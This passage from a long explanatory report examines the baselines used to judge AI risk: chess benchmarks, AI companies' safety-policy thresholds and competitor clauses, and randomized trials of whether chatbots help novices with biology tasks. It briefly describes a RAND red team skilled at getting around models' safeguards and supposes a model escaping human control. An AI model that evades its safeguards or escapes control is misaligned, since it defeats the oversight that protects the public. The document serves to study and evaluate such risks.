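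This reply correctly implies that a language model doesn't have to beat Stockfish to have learned something worth measuring. But it also makes the tests depend on the assumption that a model which plays better does so because it reasons better. Stockfish plays superhuman chess and can do nothing else, so stronger play doesn't always come from better reasoning.

The evidence for that assumption is mixed. *LLM CHESS* found that reasoning models did much better than the others, that more effort usually helped, and that scores correlated moderately with scores on a competitive programming test. But o4-mini gained 23 points from a change in how it received the board. On the Lichess leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a non-reasoning model from 2023, outranks o3 and GPT-5.1. It is not the better reasoner, but it may have learned more from written records of games. Liu and colleagues trained a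 small model, Qwen3-8B, specifically on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models. A developer could raise a chess score this way without improving the model's general reasoning.

A random opponent is the right choice for testing whether a model can play a complete legal game. It takes little compute, and in 2024 and 2025 it exposed problems that a strong engine would have hidden by winning too quickly. However, it can't rank models that always beat it. A tournament between language models is enough for choosing among general models or tracking progress from one generation to the next. An engine with adjustable strength is needed to measure how well the models play.

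Stockfish at full strength is the right baseline for someone who wants the best move in a position or wants to know what machines can do at chess. A language model that reached a rating of 2,800 next year would be a remarkable general model, but its moves would be no stronger than those a chess player can already get from free software.

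## What AI companies' safety policies compare a new model with

The best specialized chess program has a public rating, but no comparable measure shows how much existing tools help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies therefore choose their own baselines when they judge whether a new model adds to these dangers. Their safety policies describe these baselines, the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and the safeguards the company would then need. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model needs those safeguards.

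### What each company has written

For its "High" level of biological and chemical risk, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a new model with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A model reaches that level if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help, compared with those tools, in creating a known threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards against misuse before it can release the model.

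OpenAI wrote this in April 2025 and was still using it in September 2026. In May 2026 it repeated the 2021 baseline in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new California and European Union laws. OpenAI (2026) said then that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to change the older framework. But in September it still applied the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*, when it classed its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

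For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's framework instead uses a 2024 baseline, comparing a model's effect with what the company's own researchers could do that year. The cybersecurity levels give no year and mostly describe what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. However, OpenAI closely tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools. It again gives 2021 as an example of the cutoff date for those tools.

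The newer document also uses different baselines within a single scale. A model in the lowest tier for weapons risk offers "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, with no year given, while the next tier compares models with the tools of 2021. Because some search engines now write answers with AI, a model could add little to today's search engines but greatly improve on the tools of 2021, which would put it in both tiers.

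Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, uses a later date in its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do development work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". For weapons that already exist, the threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and the policy gives no baseline. For AI research, the baseline is the speed of progress before AI contributed much to it. Anthropic looks for a doubling of that speed that AI could plausibly have caused.

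Google DeepMind and Meta have compared their models with other companies' models, in passages that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) that it might adjust a model's security if the model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. Google replaced that version with version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".

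| Company | Baseline | Date of text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical risk | April 2025, repeated May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023, for new chemical and biological weapons | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security, when setting security levels | September 2025, since replaced |
| Meta | Everything except the model itself | February 2025 |
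| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including downloadable models | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | February 2025 |

None of these passages mentions specialized software, such as programs that predict protein structures or scan code for security flaws. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon use the word "tools", which could include such software, but Amazon's only example is internet search. An evaluator who followed that example would leave specialized software out.

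The dates also exclude many newer specialized tools. A 2021 baseline would include AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, because Google DeepMind released its code that July, but it would exclude most of the AI biology software released since. Anthropic's footnote restricts only AI models, so read literally, it keeps today's conventional software in the baseline but excludes every specialized AI model released after 2023. Anthropic may not have intended this, but its policy doesn't specify how to treat specialized models.

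### Ten small increases

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. By these definitions, the baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic tie to a date are pre-AI, while Microsoft's is post-AI because it includes current downloadable models. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which type they use.

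Their main concern is a shift toward post-AI baselines. As an invented example, suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and ten new models each add 0.4 percentage points. If every company allows a release to add at most 0.5 points, all ten models meet the limit, but together they raise the yearly chance to 5%.

| After release | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI world |
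|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

With a post-AI baseline, all ten releases pass, even though the risk ends up five times as high as it started, and none of the ten assessments shows the full increase. With a pre-AI baseline, the second release fails. The post-AI baseline also gives companies a reason to release in small steps. A company could not release a model that added 4 points at once, but it could reach the same risk level through ten smaller updates.

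Comparing a new model with the pre-AI world can overstate the risk it adds. Suppose an eleventh model is no more capable than the tenth and adds no risk. The comparison would still attribute a 4-point increase in yearly risk to it, although withholding it would leave that risk at 5%. The figures for successive models also can't be added to find the total increase. For the first ten models, they sum to 0.4 + 0.8 + … + 4.0 = 22 points, although the risk has risen by only 4, because each figure after the first includes the risk added by earlier models.

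A pre-AI baseline is also hard to test. Researchers can ask volunteers not to use chatbots, but they can't recreate the internet of 2021, and the volunteers may already have learned things from chatbots. The comparison depends more on judgment when the baseline date is earlier.

The two baselines suit different decisions. A pre-AI baseline shows how much AI has changed the danger so far, which matters to a government deciding whether to act, while a post-AI baseline shows what would change if one company held back one model. OpenAI uses both in its framework. It measures a model's biological and chemical capability against the tools of 2021, but when its safety advisers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models. A model could therefore count as dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but need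 only weaker safeguards because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because, in the example, each company is responsible for only a small part of the total.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

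The post-AI baseline matters most when a company uses it to relax its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, examined policies that allow this. Of the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six (the companies in the first table) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a company might lower its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

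Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI has to confirm "rigorously" that the competitor's model is as dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim. These conditions prevent OpenAI from just copying a careless rival. But if the rival then relaxed its safeguards further, the same clause would allow OpenAI to lower its own again, as long as they remained slightly more protective.

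Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Throughout this period Anthropic was also committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. That commitment changed in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't.

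Under the current policy, if Anthropic concludes that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

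Competitors' behavior can also make Anthropic stricter. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. This second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make the case. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

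Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons well. A company has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own and judge the competitor's safeguards, some of which may be secret. Companies struggle to assess the danger of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. Misjudging either the model or its safeguards can lead a company to lower its own protection without good reason, and competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. Outsiders have little means of checking these judgments. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's latest policy, the framework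 still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Even a correct comparison doesn't guarantee that the total risk would stay the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say it would do so only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Switching may be hard if the company's own model is available on a website but the competitor's has to be downloaded and run on expensive hardware. Williams and colleagues consider the third condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths that a criminal could combine.

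Accidents are a clearer case, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a poorly protected chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million. A competitor with 100 million users would harm 100 people. If a company with 400 million users then lowered its safeguards to the same level, it would harm another 400 people, and the competitor's 100 would not excuse that. The risk of a model escaping human control similarly grows with the number of models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

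Williams and colleagues also describe two ways standards could decline across the industry. One company could abandon its safeguards and prompt the others to follow quickly, or many companies could make small reductions that nobody notices until they have added up, as in the ten releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same gradual "risk creep".

European transport regulators also compare new risks with existing ones, using the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing systems. The clauses in AI policies can instead compare a new model with the most careless competitor's. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because another airline had caused more deaths.

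### Why measure marginal risk at all

None of these problems makes marginal risk a bad measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, about models that anyone can download. They want evidence that a model adds to what people can already do, not just that it will explain something dangerous. The paper proposes six steps for assessing a possible misuse:

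1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Scam emails illustrate the steps. A criminal might use a model to write more convincing messages (step 1). Criminals already write such messages by hand or copy them from one another (step 2), while spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments stop many of the scams (step 3). Evidence that a model writes fluent emails is not enough for step 4, which requires showing that more of its emails get past the filters or that more people lose money. Even then, filters may be able to adapt (step 5). The answer also depends on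 whether writing the message was ever the hard part of the scam, an assumption that belongs in step 6.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the framework to existing research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse. They found that the research provided too little evidence to determine how much open models added to the risk from earlier technology, so the added risk could be large or small.

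The framework also covers specialized tools, which belong in step 2 if they help attackers and in step 3 if they help defenders. A program that finds security flaws, for example, belongs in both, because companies can use it to fix the flaws and criminals can use it to exploit them. An assessment that counted such tools only as existing risk would overstate how dangerous the world was before the model, and so understate how much risk the model adds.

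In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which put more emphasis on marginal risk than the first draft did. Assessing marginal risk is only one part of this voluntary guidance, which also asks developers to predict how people might misuse a model, plan how they will manage the risk, protect the model from theft, and respond to misuse after release.

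There is also a practical argument for comparing a model with its rivals, which is that a safeguard on one model does little good if people can freely get the same help from another. The safeguard may still block legitimate requests from scientists and security workers, and it takes the company money and time. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 of its framework that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced" unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic goes further, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

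This argument is sometimes sound. If another model is free to download, as capable as the company's own and well known to the people who might misuse it, restricting the company's model won't stop them. But the argument concerns only what one company can achieve by itself, and gives no reason to think that the total risk is acceptable.

### When everyone has the same excuse

The total risk can be unacceptable even if each model adds little to it. In the example of the ten releases, a government might decide that a 5% yearly risk of disaster is intolerable. The total would still be too high even though the tenth model added only 0.4 percentage points, and stopping that model alone would not be enough.

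The problem is worse when one model can replace another. Suppose an attacker could use either of two equally capable models to carry out an attack that would be impossible if neither were available. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because the attacker could use the other. Read literally, Meta's 2025 definition would put neither model at the highest risk level, since removing either "particular model" alone would not prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues point out that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

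Courts have faced this problem too. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a form of cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some legal systems reject that defense and hold every owner liable. The comparison isn't exact, because an attacker deliberately chooses to use a model, whereas asbestos causes harm without such a choice. But it shows that "it would have happened anyway" can be true of each contributor and still be a poor reason to excuse them all.

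The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding whether one more safeguard is worth adding while its competitors stay as they are, and total risk is the right one for deciding whether the situation is acceptable and whether companies should have to act together. A small marginal risk does not show that the situation is acceptable or that joint action is unnecessary. Anthropic's current policy at least guards against this mistake by requiring an account of the absolute risk alongside any marginal argument. However, it still lets the company decide whether to go ahead, and it depends on governments to regulate the other companies.

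### Counting specialized tools

Existing software raises the same issues as a competitor's model. In a hypothetical type of fraud that depends on forged documents, forgers can use a specialized program, a language model or both. The invented figures below show how many of every 1,000 attempts succeed.

| Who is forging | Neither | Program only | Model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forgers | 60 | 100 | 80 | 110 |
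| Untrained people | 20 | 25 | 40 | 120 |

If an evaluator ignores the program, the model adds 20 successes for each group. Counting the program lowers the figure to 10 for trained forgers, because the program already does most of what the model could do for them. It raises the figure to 95 for untrained people, because they can hardly use the program alone but the model can run it for them. As with the plant app, counting existing tools lowers the estimate only for people who can already use them, and can raise it when the model makes the tools usable by more people.

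A dated baseline can hide this. Suppose the program came out in 2023. An evaluator who compares trained forgers using both the program and the model with trained forgers limited to 2021 technology would find 50 more successes and might credit them all to the model, even though the program alone accounts for 40 of them. The figure of 50 correctly describes how much more dangerous trained forgers have become since 2021, but it greatly overstates what would change if the model disappeared.

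However the evaluator divides the responsibility, trained forgers with both tools succeed 110 times in 1,000. If that is too many, the low marginal figure for the model is a reason to look at the program as well. But the program's maker can make the same excuse as the model's developer. Removing only the model would prevent 10 of the 110 frauds and removing only the program would prevent 30, but removing both would prevent 50.

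## Biology trials that compare a chatbot with the internet

The figures in the forgery table were invented, but researchers have run real trials in biology that compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet.

Trials that compare a chatbot with the internet became necessary when written tests could no longer rule out high risk. Until then, companies could cite their models' below-expert scores on biology tests as a sign of low risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That result did not show that anyone with a chatbot now had an expert's abilities.

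But a test score measures only the model's performance alone. It doesn't measure uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with the model and without it. Someone who could have found the same answers with a search engine gains little from a model that provides them. Experts also write the test questions, using technical terms and including the relevant details, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the work by hand. A test can also understate how much a model helps, because it usually scores a single reply, while a user can ask follow-up questions for hours and check one model against another.

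A trial with a control group directly measures the difference a model makes. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and compare the success rates. Because assignment is random, only chance can make one group more talented than the other, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much chance might matter. The comparison also subtracts whatever help the control group had, so the result depends on what the researchers let that group use.

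### Twelve planning teams in 2023

An early trial of this kind tested planning, with no laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a 2024 report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest from the research organization RAND, describes how 12 teams of three people played malicious groups and wrote attack plans for four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called "LLM A" in the report, and one had the internet and "LLM B". Both models dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

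Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. The report combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. This method suits the subject because a plan fails if either its biological or its operational part fails. A plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other would get 3 overall, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

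The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a language model averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan was scored as satisfactory.

The exercise had four teams in one group and eight in the other, so it could have detected only a large effect. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for the effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Scores for the internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and three extra teams showed even more clearly how much the choice of people mattered. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12, although both had a model. A team of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, but without biology experience, scored 5.24, the highest. Mouton and colleagues attribute that team's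 biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers. The team was also scored by only four judges, without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

The models' safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users spent time coaxing it and checking its facts. The exercise found no sign that two 2023 chatbots, with their safeguards on, made the plans better, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

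### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of hands-on work that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together model a complex virology project, using low-risk substitutes. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and were given goals but no instructions.

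The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those models ran without the filters that usually screen for dangerous requests, so refusals should have mattered less than in the RAND exercise. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before assignment. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

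The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. The other two tasks were a warm-up and an extension. The brackets show 95% intervals. The intervals for each group are calculated from the number of people who succeeded, using the paper's method.

| Task | With language models | Internet only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
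| All three core tasks | 5.2% (2.0 to 12.6) | 6.6% (2.8 to 14.5) | –1.4 (–9.9 to 6.9) |
| Warm-up | 82% (72 to 89) | 78% (67 to 86) | 4.2 (–8.6 to 16.9) |
| First core task | 69% (58 to 78) | 55% (44 to 66) | 13.6 (–1.8 to 28.1) |
| Second core task | 16% (9 to 25) | 18% (11 to 29) | –2.8 (–14.9 to 9.2) |
| Third core task | 18% (11 to 28) | 12% (6 to 21) | 6.3 (–5.2 to 17.8) |
| Extension | 10% (5 to 19) | 7% (3 to 14) | 3.8 (–5.6 to 13.4) |

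On the main measure, four people with language models succeeded and five without them did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't distinguish a model that more than doubles a novice's chances from one that cuts them by three quarters.

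The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, 40% with models and 19% without. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

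Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and its members succeeded on the first core task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models completed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. However, Hong and colleagues made several such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one positive result among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

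Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pools all five tasks, they estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

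Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model spot what was going wrong. People who used the models more were not measurably more successful at the first core task. Both groups named YouTube as helpful most often, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

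METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

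### Novices at a computer

Language models helped much more with tasks that participants could finish at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. "Dual-use" knowledge can be used for good or harm.

Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using the internet alone, so the study could compare each person's performance with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

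Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so they rose from about 5 to 95 to about 17 to 83, which is a factor of about 3.9 (it differs from 4.16 because the percentages are rounded). The accuracy itself is 3.4 times as high, which is still a large effect.

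The study also compared the novices with experts on four tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 had done well, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Experts outscored novices with models only on a test of molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison shows that novices with models can outscore experts without them on some written questions, but not who would do better if both had models and the same amount of time.

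Models working alone often did even better than the novices who could consult models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of those novices. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including this AI-alone condition, and the result here suggests that many novices ignored good advice or failed to obtain it. The novices beat the best model on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%. However, a few participants had found that test's questions online, so the lead may not reflect skill, even though Zhang and colleagues responded by ending data collection for the test early.

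Models made no measurable difference to scores on one long virology task. People with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the problem, so the task became one of reading rather than finding information. If they are right, giving the control arm one good source was enough to remove the uplift. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

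The study is also limited because its results on written questions come from ten people, and because some of the 57 participants had tested language models before and may have used them better than most beginners would. About 90% of those with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, unlike several of RAND's teams two years earlier.

### Wrong advice at a computer-based step

The desk study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models, yet the benefit was large at a desk and small or absent in the laboratory. A natural explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice and can't get from a chatbot's description.

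Rodriguez, Mak and Admans show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this is only part of the explanation. For their November 2026 analysis, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, they used participants' chat transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They looked closely at the second core task, on which the group with models had done slightly worse. In its first step, which requires only a computer and which language models should be good at, participants choose the right inputs from a supplied list and a suitable method for combining them.

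In the original count, they seemed to be. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting inputs, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to come from unskilled hands. But many of the 56 had requested several inputs, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted, using what each person's notebook recorded for the last attempt:

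| People with language models | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested inputs | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right inputs | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Among people who had passed the computer-based step, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded in the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) in the recount. In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so some of the failures that looked like clumsiness began with that advice.

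The 41% probably overestimates what other novices would achieve, because people who got the first step right despite bad advice may have been more careful throughout. It is also imprecise, since there were only 29 of these people and the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. The recount covers only people who had models, but uplift also depends on the control arm, where 14 of 76 people completed the same task, slightly more than in the group with models.

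By a rough calculation, the mistakes might have turned an uplift of 14 percentage points into a deficit of three. If better advice had taken all 60 people past the computer-based step, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. The calculation assumes that the people who went wrong were as capable at the bench as those who didn't, which favors the models.

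According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. They also handle badly written questions much better, which is important because novices often don't know how to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that new trials could find more uplift. But the improvement they report is in the models' advice, and better advice doesn't guarantee better results, just as o3's score on virology questions didn't. Measuring how much the better advice improves results would require another trial with people in a laboratory.

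### How long a null result lasts

Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. The reanalysis gives a specific reason for this warning. If a trial finds no benefit partly because the models gave wrong answers, that finding no longer applies once new models give right ones. The trial is therefore not evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe. It doesn't show that they are dangerous either, because a lack of hands-on skill may still stop most novices. Even among people who had chosen correctly, only 41% succeeded, and the trial left out several stages that a real project would need.

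Evidence that a model provides no uplift goes out of date faster than evidence that it does. If the models of 2025 had clearly helped novices, there would be little reason to expect more accurate models to help them less, unless better safeguards blocked that help.

The control arm's results are also useful for designing later trials. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how well novices would do with the internet alone, and METR considers settling this one of the trial's main benefits. A future trial will still need its own control arm, since people and websites change, but its designers can now expect a success rate closer to 7% than to 19%.

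Trials are too slow to run on every new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using their results to check the written tests that companies can repeat for every model. Between trials, a company might release a model that turns out to need stronger safeguards. METR thinks this may be tolerable if the company can still strengthen them, which it can't do for a model that people have downloaded. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

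### What the control arms could use

"Internet only" meant something slightly different in each trial:

| Trial | Search and other sources | AI summaries in search results | Specialized biology software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (2023 models) | English-language internet; no dark web or printed material | Not mentioned in the rules | Not mentioned in the rules |
| Hong and colleagues (2025 models) | Search engines, videos, public databases, textbooks; forums to read but not post on; no chat or email | Blocked | Not mentioned in the rules |
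| Zhang and colleagues (2025 models) | Standard internet search and other information sources | Switched off | Not mentioned in the rules |

Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control arm still reported using one, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had participants switch to Google's plain "Web" results but could not rule out that some used a chatbot elsewhere.

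Turning off AI summaries makes sense if the aim is to measure everything that language models add, and it is the closest a trial can easily get to the pre-AI baselines in some companies' safety policies. But it also gives the control group less help than ordinary search engine users get, since they now see AI-written answers without asking for them. These trials don't measure how much a chatbot adds to the internet as most people use it today, and that gain could be smaller than the one they do measure.

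None of the three trials had an arm with specialized tools and no language model. The biology trials have at most two of the forgery table's four groups (neither tool, either one alone, or both). Those two are not clearly defined, because the rules do not establish whether participants could use specialized software that they found online. Both arms had the same access to such software, so the comparison between them is still fair, but it cannot show what the software contributed.

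As with forgery, a trial that leaves out specialized software may overstate what a chatbot adds for people who can already run that software, and understate how much novices would gain from a language model that runs it for them. For the computer-based step in the second core task, for example, a group with suitable software and no chatbot could have shown whether novices needed a language model, or whether an older tool would have helped them avoid the chatbots' mistakes.

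The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study come closest to such a group. They could use any resource except language models and their own colleagues, so they could have used specialized software. But they had years of training, so we can't tell from their scores how much the software would help people without that training.

Active Site says future trials could study biological design tools and more experienced participants, such as PhD students. One obstacle is recruiting enough people. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need about 320 people per group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial with four groups would need nearly 1,300 people, more than eight times as many as took part in 2025. It could use fewer people if it measured success on an easier task, such as the first core task, which more than half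 of the control group completed.

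## Specialized biology tools and the language models that operate them

Biologists have a lot of specialized software, most of which a beginner can't run. AI agents can now run some of it for the beginner. The trials that compared a chatbot with the internet did not measure how much this adds to what a beginner can do.

### What biological tools do

A biological tool is software or a model specialized for a biological task. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe the AI-enabled ones as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Other tools work in the opposite direction, proposing sequences for a protein with the shape or property the user specifies.

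Protein design tools are useful because there are too many possible proteins to search by trial and error. Proteins contain 20 common kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. A tool trained on known proteins can narrow these down to a set of plausible sequences small enough for a laboratory to test, which may speed up the search for drugs and vaccines.

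Most of these tools have needed expert users. According to the Frontier Model Forum's July brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a user often has to choose a suitable tool, operate it by typing commands, prepare the input correctly, write short programs, interpret technical output and connect several tools. This takes knowledge of both biology and computing. Experts also have to sort through the results, because many proposed designs don't work.

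Only some biology tools raise concerns about misuse. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on tools that predict biological function or propose new designs, since these could replace some of the expertise and laboratory work that a weapons project would need. It sets aside the many tools that only display, label or analyze existing biological data.

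### Rating 57 tools

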